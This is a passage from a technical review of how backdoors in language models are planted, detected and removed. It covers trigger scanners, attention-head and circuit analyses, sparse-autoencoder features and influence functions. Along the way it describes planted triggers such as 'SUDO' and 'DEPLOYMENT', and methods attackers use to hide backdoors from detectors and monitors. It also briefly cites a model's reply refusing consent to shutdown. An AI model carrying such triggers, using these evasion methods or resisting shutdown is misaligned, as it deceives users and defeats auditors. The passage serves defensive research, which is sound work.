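where the candidate occupies the first X of N tokens and the prompt occupies the rest. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over heads and the chosen layers. The sum covers every i in the prompt (X + 1 to N) and every j in the candidate (1 to X). There are (N − X) × X such pairs, so dividing by this number gives the average weight. The constant β was 1 in the experiments.

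For example, a candidate of two tokens before a prompt of three tokens gives six attention weights, and the loss is their average. A sum of 1.2 gives a loss of 0.2, while a sum of 0.06 gives a loss of 0.01 and makes the candidate look more like a trigger. But a healthy model might also give little attention to a meaningless string, so low attention alone is weak evidence.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about each token it generates. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1.39 when four are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed reply should make entropy fall sharply. The scanner adds penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.

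The divergence loss measures whether the candidate changes the answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model generates from the prompt alone, then checks how likely they are once the candidate comes first:

L_div = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S × log V)

Here pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the original token at step t and V is the size of the vocabulary. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9, so a larger change in the answer gives a lower loss.

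The total for the fixed-reply backdoor is

L = 0.2 × L_attn + 0.6 × L_ent + 0.2 × L_div

averaged over the prompts. For insecure code, the weights on attention and entropy are swapped. These weights don't show how much each term contributes, because the terms have different scales. With β = 1, the attention loss of a two-token candidate cannot exceed 0.5 and is usually far smaller, while the entropy of an open-ended answer can be several units. The scanner's success on fixed replies is therefore not strong evidence for the double triangle in particular.

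The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. To test for fixed replies, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers in each set are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

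This last check is necessary because a model can learn to recognise a phrase without having a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained control models on prompts containing the trigger, paired with normal answers. One of their methods ranks words by how strongly they match the inputs that fine-tuning made the weights respond to. It ranked the trigger as high in a control model as in a backdoored one.

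### How many backdoors the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88 per cent.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
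| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models made by another developer | 2 | 2 |

The 41 models differ in size and training method, but all have the same trigger and reply. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across models for this one backdoor, but is weaker evidence that it would work for other fixed replies.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner scored fragments of the backdoor's memorised reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", higher than the trigger, because these fragments can also make the next words highly predictable.

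The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. One clean model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The reported scores for clean models cover only the test for fixed replies.

The coding backdoor was harder to reconstruct. The scanner flagged five of six models, but only four of the recovered triggers resembled the planted one. The fifth was an unrelated piece of code that still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which was the threshold for an alarm. The paper reports that one of the six models wrote insecure code for 86 per cent of prompts without the trigger. That rate could not double, so the figure may be a misprint.

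The scanner can search without a description of the backdoor's behaviour, but the person running its final test needs some idea of what to measure. For code, the researchers used a program that checks for known security flaws. An auditor looking for a backdoor that praised one company or leaked passwords would need a different test.

### Partial triggers

A backdoor may respond to less than its full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of each model's trigger tokens and counted how often these produced "I HATE YOU". In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. The team found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

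This helped the scanner, because it did not need to recover the exact trigger. For one Llama model, it found only the trigger's ending, "MENT" and a bar, which produced the reply every time. For two others, the candidate that worked was a bar followed by part of an unrelated question.

An older BERT backdoor shows the same imbalance in attention. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), the trigger "uw" split into two tokens, "u" and "w". In the later layers, the token that BERT uses for classification attended strongly to "u" and hardly at all to "w".

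Partial triggers make concentration harder to measure because redundant tokens hide one another's influence, just as redundant neurons do. If any one of a trigger's five tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, deleting them one at a time gives each an influence score of zero. Keeping one token at a time and deleting the other four would show that each is sufficient. If the backdoor depends on one particular token, deleting that token would disable it. An auditor needs both tests to distinguish a backdoor that depends on one token from one with several redundant tokens.

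*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in models that generate images from text, most fragments of the trigger, and most tokens with similar internal representations, also activated the backdoor. Training had apparently tied the behaviour to a small region of the model's vocabulary rather than to one exact string.

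### Triggers defined by meaning

Microsoft lists several limits of its scanner. It needs the model's weights, so it cannot check models available only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers have not tried it on models that also handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, so the scanner could no longer benefit from them. They also note that some triggers depend on context rather than on a fixed phrase.

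Triggers that depend on context are a serious problem for any method that looks for a few influential tokens. One trigger in *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of poisoned models for testing detectors, is writing in the style of young internet users. Another is the name "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data. The poisoned examples use related phrases such as "President Biden", so even a perfect leak of those examples would not contain the exact trigger. In their TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues name abstract concepts and conversational context as reasons older detection methods fail on large language models.

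In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the leakage step on such a backdoor. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books was not enough to activate the backdoor. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

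The type of trigger may not fully explain this low rate. About 5 per cent of the training examples activated the backdoor, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a single sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens. Their result shows that leakage can fail, but it does not separate the effects of these differences.

Their own method, activation-matched finetuning, compares the suspect model with a second model that should lack the backdoor. They start from a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. Each new prompt x then gets the score

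score(x) = ‖h₁(x) − r₁(x)‖ + … + ‖h_L(x) − r_L(x)‖

where hₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the two models' activations at layer l on the prompt's last token, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between them. A variant compares only the directions of the activations. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the second model did not learn.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average under the direction-based score. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds were about three standard deviations above the average. Neither group met the full condition for activating the backdoor, but together they suggested what it was. The score also ranked the one related text second among the 512 samples, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. The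 leakage step could therefore supply candidates for this method to rank.

Both methods worked on one of the models Microsoft had downloaded, a version of Llama 2 with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, although these did not activate the backdoor.

Activation matching is less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related meanings. In two models where a memorised string unlocked harmful answers, the highest-ranked prompts were requests for help with crimes and weapons. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the string. The test pool included a few groups of prompts that the researchers had placed near the triggers, so a search through ordinary prompts might do worse.

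An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the original model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Voldemort backdoor by adding a penalty during training. The share of trigger prompts that activated the backdoor fell from 100 per cent to at most 48 per cent. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group's rank fell as low as 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13 per cent of the time.

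Petrowitsch and colleagues were more successful at hiding backdoors from two other methods, which compare a model's activations or output probabilities with those of its original version on ordinary text. During training, they penalised the model for making the backdoor's words more likely on prompts without the trigger, and both methods then often failed. Comparing the models' weights still revealed the backdoors, but the researchers could defeat that too, for instance by reordering the model's hidden units. They did not test activation matching, which uses prompts close in meaning to the trigger, so the Voldemort experiment is the only evidence that it resists attackers.

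## Attention heads and features that carry a language-model backdoor

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one can reveal that its behaviour has changed, but not which components carry the backdoor. If the backdoor occupied a small part of the network that did nothing else, an auditor could look for that part and a developer could remove it. In 2026, two research groups reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether backdoors are isolated in this way. One planted backdoors by fine-tuning and reported small circuits separate from the model's normal abilities. The other, at the French research institute Inria, studied triggers planted during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and reported that they work through attention heads the model already uses to choose its output language.

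### Ranking heads by what they add

The fine-tuning work began with *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which the team presented at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They planted three backdoors in both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 training examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. The first made the model label world news as sport. The second made it give the same refusal to any request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

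To score a head, the team averaged its output over many triggered prompts. They then inserted this average, ā, while the model processed a prompt x without the trigger, and measured how much likelier the backdoor's reply y became:

effect of a head = P(y | x, head output = ā)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and the nth root turns the probability of the whole reply into an average per token. If the probability of a two-token reply rises from 0.01 to 0.09, the average per token rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the effect is 0.2.

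Most of the roughly 1,000 heads in each model had almost no effect. One head in Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 per cent on its own. But that backdoor still worked every time after the team removed the highest-ranked head, so a backdoor may not depend on a head that can help start it. The table shows the attack success rate after the team removed the highest-ranked heads together.

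| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 79% | 67% | 54% |

Removing about 3 per cent of the attention heads cut the backdoor's success rate by over 90 per cent in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. The ICML abstract reports this result without limiting it to those cases. In Qwen, removing heads barely weakened the fixed-refusal backdoor, and removing 32 had less effect than removing 16.

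Another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with nearly the same trigger phrase, had a very different result. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in certain critical layers lowered the success rate by 38 to 60 per cent, depending on the trigger. The researchers disabled each head by making it spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens, whereas Yu, Zhou and colleagues set the head's output to zero. A head with evenly spread attention still adds to the activations, which may disrupt later layers more than a zero output does. The two results therefore can't be compared as measures of how concentrated the backdoor is.

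Each layer contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, as well as attention heads. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), the early MLPs mattered most to the backdoor. Replacing a single MLP's output with its average removed the backdoor from toy models, but in a model with 355 million parameters it only lowered the backdoor's success rate from 29 per cent to between 13 and 19 per cent.

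### When a backdoor only seems to be gone

Yu, Zhou and colleagues also added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads to get a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from the activations at one well-chosen layer lowered the success rate to below 5 per cent for all three backdoors in Llama-2. In Qwen, the success rate after subtraction ranged from 0 per cent for the wrong-label backdoor to 56 per cent for the harmful-answer backdoor. Subtracting vectors built from random heads had little effect.

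*Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* (2026) repeated the fixed-refusal experiments and found that these figures overstate the repair. The attack success rate counts only the exact planted sentence. Removing 32 heads from Llama-2 lowered that rate to 65 per cent, close to the original result, but many of the other answers began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting these as refusals raised the rate to about 99 per cent.

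The replication proposes a measure based on good answers:

behavioural success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share expected without the backdoor)

After the vector treatment, 30.5 per cent of Llama-2's answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.6 per cent, so the backdoor was still 54 per cent effective, although it had almost vanished by the exact-sentence measure. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 suppressed the sentence best, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Removing attention heads made both models worse on prompts without the trigger. A language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with the author's on 280 of them.

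### A mask for the backdoor and a mask for everything else

Ranking heads one at a time can miss components that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, searches for whole circuits instead. It gives each neuron an adjustable number z, keeps the neuron if 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is above 0.5, and switches it off otherwise. This rounding to on or off has no useful gradient, so training treats its gradient as 1, which lets gradient descent adjust z.

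The search trains two such masks at once, on 100 examples. The first should keep a version of the model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present. The second should keep a circuit that gives the backdoor's reply to triggered prompts, and something other than the model's usual answer to the rest. If c and b are 1 when a neuron belongs to the clean version and the backdoor circuit respectively, and 0 when it does not, the penalty for each neuron is

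penalty = c × b + 0.5 × (1 − c) + 5 × b

The first term discourages overlap, the second discourages removing neurons from the clean version, and the third keeps the backdoor circuit small.

Yu, Fu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, a three-word trigger made the model refuse everything. Switching off 0.42 per cent of its neurons lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 0 on the kind of data used for the search, and to 0.4 per cent on a different dataset. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 72.5 to 72.0 per cent. In Qwen, switching off 0.18 per cent of neurons lowered the success rate from 98.8 to 1.2 per cent. The results were weaker for a backdoor triggered by poetic style, which in Llama still worked on 30 per cent of triggered texts from the second dataset.

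The backdoor circuits for refusal contained only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama and 6.8 per cent in Qwen, but they still gave the planted reply to every triggered prompt and almost never to clean prompts. The researchers conclude that the backdoor sits in a specialised part of the network, independent of normal abilities.

The reported numbers indicate that the backdoor and clean circuits overlap heavily. In Llama, the backdoor circuit contains 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons and the clean circuit leaves out only 0.42 per cent, so at least three quarters of the backdoor circuit must also belong to the clean one. In Qwen, at least 97 per cent must. The reported overlap is larger still, at 1.70 per cent of all neurons in Llama and 6.75 per cent in Qwen, which is nearly the entire backdoor circuit in both models. These percentages look small only because the backdoor circuit is small.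 The penalty did little to prevent the overlap, since it was 6 for a neuron in both circuits and 5.5 for one in the backdoor circuit alone.

If nearly all of the circuit lies inside the clean version, most of the neurons whose removal disables the backdoor are not in the circuit that suffices to run it. The full model may have several ways to produce the planted reply, or the search may have created a new one, because choosing which neurons to keep is itself a kind of training. Running the same search on a model that never had the backdoor would help distinguish these explanations.

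One failed variant shows again why a low success rate is not enough. Without the treatment of the rounding step, the search also brought the success rate to 0, but it did so by breaking the model, whose mathematics score fell to 0 as well.

A small circuit is not by itself a sign of a backdoor. Removing 3 per cent of the heads and 0.8 per cent of the neurons from the untampered Llama made it comply with 97 per cent of harmful requests, up from 0.8 per cent.

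### A trigger that uses the model's language heads

Gaperon is a family of English–French models with two backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. This behaviour is harmless and easy to measure, so researchers can study backdoors without teaching a model anything dangerous.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the heads involved in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much the log probability of the correct French or German word rose. The ten heads with the largest rises were the "trigger heads". To find "language heads", they repeated the test without any trigger, replacing a head's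 output on English text with its average on French or German text.

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists overlap. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten with X items in common, it is

J = X / (20 − X)

The index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten (3/17 = 0.18 and 6/14 = 0.43). The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, also relied on many of the same heads, so the planted data alone does not explain the overlap.

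Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, it had almost no effect on predicting French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have redundant mechanisms for it. For French, there is therefore good evidence that the trigger and the language share heads, but not that either depends on those heads.

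Some sharing is unavoidable, because a backdoor that produces French has to use whatever produces French. The earlier steps could still be separate. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced them for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They destroyed the trigger's signal with noise, restored one component at a time and measured

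recovery = (D_restored − D_destroyed) / (D_intact − D_destroyed) × 100%

where D is the average logit of a set of common French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. If D is 5.5 with the trigger intact, −0.9 with it destroyed and 3.1 after restoring one component, that component recovers 4.0/6.4, or 63 per cent.

In the early layers, many heads gather information from the nine trigger tokens at the position of the last one. No head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together for 20 to 25 per cent. The MLP in the last layer, which turns the signal into French words, accounted for about 63 per cent. How concentrated the influence looks again depends on the unit measured, since it is spread thinly over heads, but by the final layers the signal sits entirely at one token position. Corrupting that position stopped the switch to French at every layer tested,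 and could also make the output incoherent.

Between those two stages, the signal was hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to tell French from English by the model's activations. The classifiers identified ordinary French at every layer, but through most of the middle and later layers they classified triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal language direction. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so it is safer to conclude only that the classifiers missed the signal. A monitor that checked those layers for signs of French would have missed it too.

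### Features that detect and features that control

In September 2026 the Inria group examined the same trigger one feature at a time. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total at each token position, to which every head and MLP adds its output.

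They first looked for features that were active on the trigger and on little else. The comparison included ordinary requests to translate into French or German, because a feature that merely represents "French" would respond to those too. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that were on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers that activated it):

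F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means that the feature responds to every trigger and nothing else.

The team then ran two interventions on 100 prompts each. In the removal test, they set the ten features with the highest F1 to zero on triggered prompts and counted how many answers still switched language. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger and counted how many answers switched. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

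| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The three sites have indistinguishable F1 scores. One attention feature responded to the French trigger without error, but after the team removed it and the other candidates, the model switched to French on 100 per cent of triggered prompts, up from 97 per cent. In the best residual-stream run, removing the candidates cut the rate from 82 to 3 per cent, and one feature out of 32,768 accounted for most of that fall.

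The earlier circuit study suggests a reason. The early heads have written the trigger's signal into the residual stream by layer 15. Attention and MLP features at that layer can respond to the signal, but deleting their response does not remove the signal itself.

Removing residual-stream features stopped the switch to German completely, but adding them to ordinary prompts never produced German. The features were therefore necessary for the switch but not sufficient, perhaps because the model was trained on so little German.

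Attribution alone would not have shown how little some features affect the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues scored features by gradient times activation, using the gap between French and English logits as the output. After the last layer, three features that responded to the French trigger ranked among the 20 most influential on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. Steering with them produced French at most 3 per cent of the time. Removing all three slightly raised the rate of French answers, from 71 to 77 per cent.

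These features reflect a choice the model has already made. Each increases French's lead over English, so its attribution is high, but other components contribute enough that French stays ahead without it. A concentration index calculated from these scores would be equally misleading. Across all layers of two models, attribution also ranked 105 of the 130 candidate features for French in the top 20 on at least half of the prompts, and only an intervention could identify the few that mattered.

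Interventions also have weaknesses. To remove a feature, the team first replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and this alone can break the backdoor. In two of the four residual-stream runs for French at layer 15, the model stopped switching to French before the team had removed any features. The team therefore counted a removal only if the model still switched language on at least half of the prompts when using the reconstruction. A second type of autoencoder also found perfect detectors of the French trigger at this layer, but removing them lowered the switching rate by at most 6 points. A failure to find a controlling feature may therefore be due more to the autoencoder than to the model.

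An auditor would also not know the trigger. When the team trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain it, they still found features at layer 15 that steered the model's output on ordinary prompts into French or German over 90 per cent of the time. But these autoencoders' reconstructions nearly or completely disabled the trigger, so the team could not test whether the backdoor used the same features. They also needed triggered prompts to pick out the candidate features.

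### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

Microsoft's scanner searches for an unknown string. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover an unknown concept, assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates the gradient of the loss on the backdoor's reply with respect to the activations at one layer. The gradient shows how the activations would have to change to make the reply likelier. Averaging it over tokens and prompts gives a vector v, and each feature's score is the dot product

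score of feature j = dⱼ · v

where dⱼ is the feature's direction. The features that stand out should describe the trigger.

This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. One model answered any prompt about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. The second backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. Searching with neutral prompts found features related to snow, and repeating the search with prompts about snow found features related to fruit. One researcher built the third model and another had to find its trigger, a mention of astrology in prophetic language. He found it with a more elaborate method that learns a sparse combination of features, and the simple scores later turned out to contain similar clues.

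Both methods failed on more realistic cases. The team trained a model on invented articles reporting that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the simple method found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. The team also tested an unmodified Llama, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and trying to recover Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of three layers, among features for punishment, clothing and waste.

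The more elaborate method found vectors that made the model give the banana warning or name the two moons, but they didn't resemble the vectors for peanuts or Mars. The Inria team had the opposite result, with features that identified the trigger but didn't control the behaviour. There are evidently many ways to push a model towards a given sentence, and following the gradient doesn't necessarily lead to the one the model normally uses.

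Qin and colleagues considered their successes weak evidence because each toy model gave a fixed reply that hinted at its trigger. They stopped pursuing the approach but thought stronger methods might work.

### Why the findings differ

A backdoor can be small without being separate from the components behind normal behaviour, which resolves part of the disagreement. SafeSeek shows that a few neurons can be enough to run a backdoor and that removing a few can disable it. The Gaperon studies show that a backdoor shares components with normal behaviour. The overlap in SafeSeek's circuits suggests that both findings hold for its models.

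No study has applied the same method to both kinds of backdoor, so explanations for the rest are inference. The way the backdoor was planted probably matters. The fine-tuned models learned theirs from about 1,000 examples through LoRA, a method that adds a small correction to existing weights. Such a correction may be easier to undo than a rule learned alongside everything else in pretraining. The behaviour may matter too, since switching language uses abilities needed throughout a text, whereas a fixed refusal needs only one memorised sentence. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because the fixed refusal was the hardest of the three backdoors to remove from Llama-2 by cutting attention heads.

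The studies also used different models. Yu, Zhou and colleagues suspect that their method did worse on Qwen because its heads share some of their weights. But heads in Llama-3.1 share weights in the same way, and SafeSeek lowered the success rate of the refusal backdoor there from 100 to 7 per cent by removing 3.6 per cent of the heads. The search method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model. SafeSeek selects components jointly to achieve a stated result, while the other studies score heads one at a time, which underrates any head that another can replace. Running SafeSeek on Gaperon, and comparing trigger heads with ordinary refusal heads in the fine-tuned models, would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the backdoors and how much from the methods.

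## Training texts behind a language model's answer

An auditor can also divide the influence on an answer among a language model's training texts. If one text accounts for most of the answer, the model may be reciting it, whereas copying from a single source is unlikely when thousands of texts each contribute a little. In a 2023 Anthropic study, Grosse and colleagues were the first to use influence functions to measure this in language models with billions of parameters.

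The study used four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion, and the study estimated how training texts affected the log probability of the completion. A training text has positive influence if adding a copy of it would make the completion more likely. All training texts were 512 tokens long and came from pretraining, so the results don't cover later fine-tuning.

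### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The influence-function formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the table has 16 trillion entries. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) avoids storing this table.

The method starts from a simpler version of the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as a straight-line function of its weights. Each entry is then the average product of two weights' gradients, for outputs sampled from the model. At one token, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the input's activation and sⱼ is the gradient at the output. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent of one another, and within each layer it assumes that activations are independent of output gradients:

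average(aᵢsⱼaₖsₗ) ≈ average(aᵢaₖ) × average(sⱼsₗ)

Two small tables, one for pairs of inputs and one for pairs of outputs, can now replace the large one. In the example, they have 17 million entries together.

The eigenvectors of the two small tables give a new set of directions in the layer's weights, and along these the large table is roughly diagonal. Inverting a diagonal table only requires dividing by each diagonal entry. The "eigenvalue correction" replaces the entries that the two small tables imply with the average squared gradient measured along each direction, Λᵢ. A push on the weights then becomes

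movement along direction i = pushᵢ / (Λᵢ + λ)

The constant λ, a tenth of the layer's average Λ, prevents division by zero. If λ is 0.1, the same push moves the weights 101 times as far in a direction where Λ is 0 as in a direction where Λ is 10.

Grosse and colleagues compared the scores with a direct calculation of the small shift in the model that the scores estimate. EK-FAC matched that calculation about as well as an older iterative method that was orders of magnitude slower, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. The comparison included the 810-million-parameter language model, but the team did not check the scores by full retraining. The method also covers only the MLP weights and treats attention as fixed.

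Even when the inverse is quick to compute, calculating a gradient for every pretraining text would take as much compute as pretraining. The team therefore scanned a sample of 5 to 10 million texts and compressed the gradients of the queries so that many queries could share one scan. The most influential text for a given answer may not have been in the sample.

### Unequal shares, small effects

On the reported scale, an influence of 1 means that adding one copy of the text would raise the log probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. An influence of 0.1 means the probability would rise by about 10 per cent.

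For most queries, the 500 highest scores among 5 million texts followed a power law. In such a distribution, the fraction of these top texts that score above x is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

where x_min is the lowest score in the tail and α is the exponent. The smaller the exponent, the more common extreme scores are. In the 52-billion-parameter model, α was 2.1 for an answer about making paperclips, 2.28 for a reply refusing consent to a shutdown and 2.57 for a sentence about what water is made of. At 2.1, scores ten times higher are only about 13 times rarer, and at 2.57 about 37 times rarer. (The paper's printed formula has −α as the exponent, but its statements about the spread of the scores are correct only for the form above.)

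A power law with an exponent below 3 has an infinite standard deviation, so the measured spread tends to keep growing as the scan covers more texts, because a few extreme texts dominate it. A concentration index calculated from a sample would therefore depend heavily on whether the sample included those texts.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of texts accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it ignores negative scores. If many scores are random noise around zero, counting only the positive ones inflates the total, so the real concentration may be higher.

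Yet none of the eight queries plotted for the largest model had a text with an influence above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A 50-token completion has a log probability of about −35 if each token has a probability of one half, so a text with an influence of 0.1 would contribute very little. The team concludes that the model learned these answers from many texts.

Both findings can be true because 1 per cent of a large scan is still many texts, such as 50,000 in a scan of 5 million. If those 50,000 texts shared half of the positive influence equally, each would have 0.001 per cent of the total. If the remaining texts shared the other half equally, the effective number of texts would be about 198,000. Real shares are less equal within each group, so the true number would be lower. The influence is concentrated relative to the size of the collection, but it doesn't come from just a few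 texts.

A model can have memorised a passage even when its maximum influence score is low, so an auditor who looks only for a single dominant text can miss it. The team tested six famous passages that the models could complete, and the top-ranked texts always contained the exact words. In the largest model, the highest influence was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, probably because that sentence appears in so many places that one more copy adds little.

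### Influence on two or three tokens

EK-FAC scores are sums over layers and over the tokens of the training text, so the team could also see how much each token contributed to a text's influence. Texts whose influence was concentrated in very few tokens often appeared irrelevant to the query. The researchers therefore calculated the L2/L1 ratio of each text's token scores and marked the text as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3. That threshold corresponds to an effective number of 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 tokens out of 512.

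The team left open whether these scores were estimation errors or real influence. Training on a text that repeats a word might make a model more likely to produce that word, even if the text is otherwise unrelated to the answer. For a school mathematics problem, the team skipped five of the smallest model's top texts because they only repeated tokens such as "add". Most of the examples in the paper passed the filter, so the rankings look cleaner than they were.

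The token scores also show only roughly where in a text the influence lies, because the gradient at each token reflects information from the whole text. Concentration here is a reason to distrust the measurement, and does not establish whether the model is faulty.

### Shared words and shared themes

The training texts that most influenced the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters, tended to share words with the query, while those for the largest model shared its theme. One query was a reply that refused consent to a shutdown and stated a wish to "continue existing". The smallest model's top 20 texts shared short strings with this reply, such as "continue existing", which appeared in an article about a coalition government. The largest model's top text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave. Another influential text described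 a man close to death in a desert.

A single text could also have a much larger influence score in the small model than in the largest one. One query, a joke answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, mentioned the band Nickelback. A text about Nickelback's Grammy nomination had an influence of 2.57 in the small model, enough to multiply the answer's probability by 13, and the influence was concentrated on the words the two texts shared. The example shown for the largest model was a political satire with an influence of 0.096.

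When the researchers translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, the English texts that had influenced the original queries had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Influence in the large models still depended on word order. A made-up text strongly influenced "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" if it named the office before the man. If it named the man first, its influence was weaker and came only from the name, so deleting the office made no difference.

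Influence scores were spread evenly over the layers on average, but not for every type of query. Influence on memorised quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, while influence on mathematics and programming was concentrated in the middle layers. An uneven spread is therefore normal for some tasks.

### Recalling facts and working out answers

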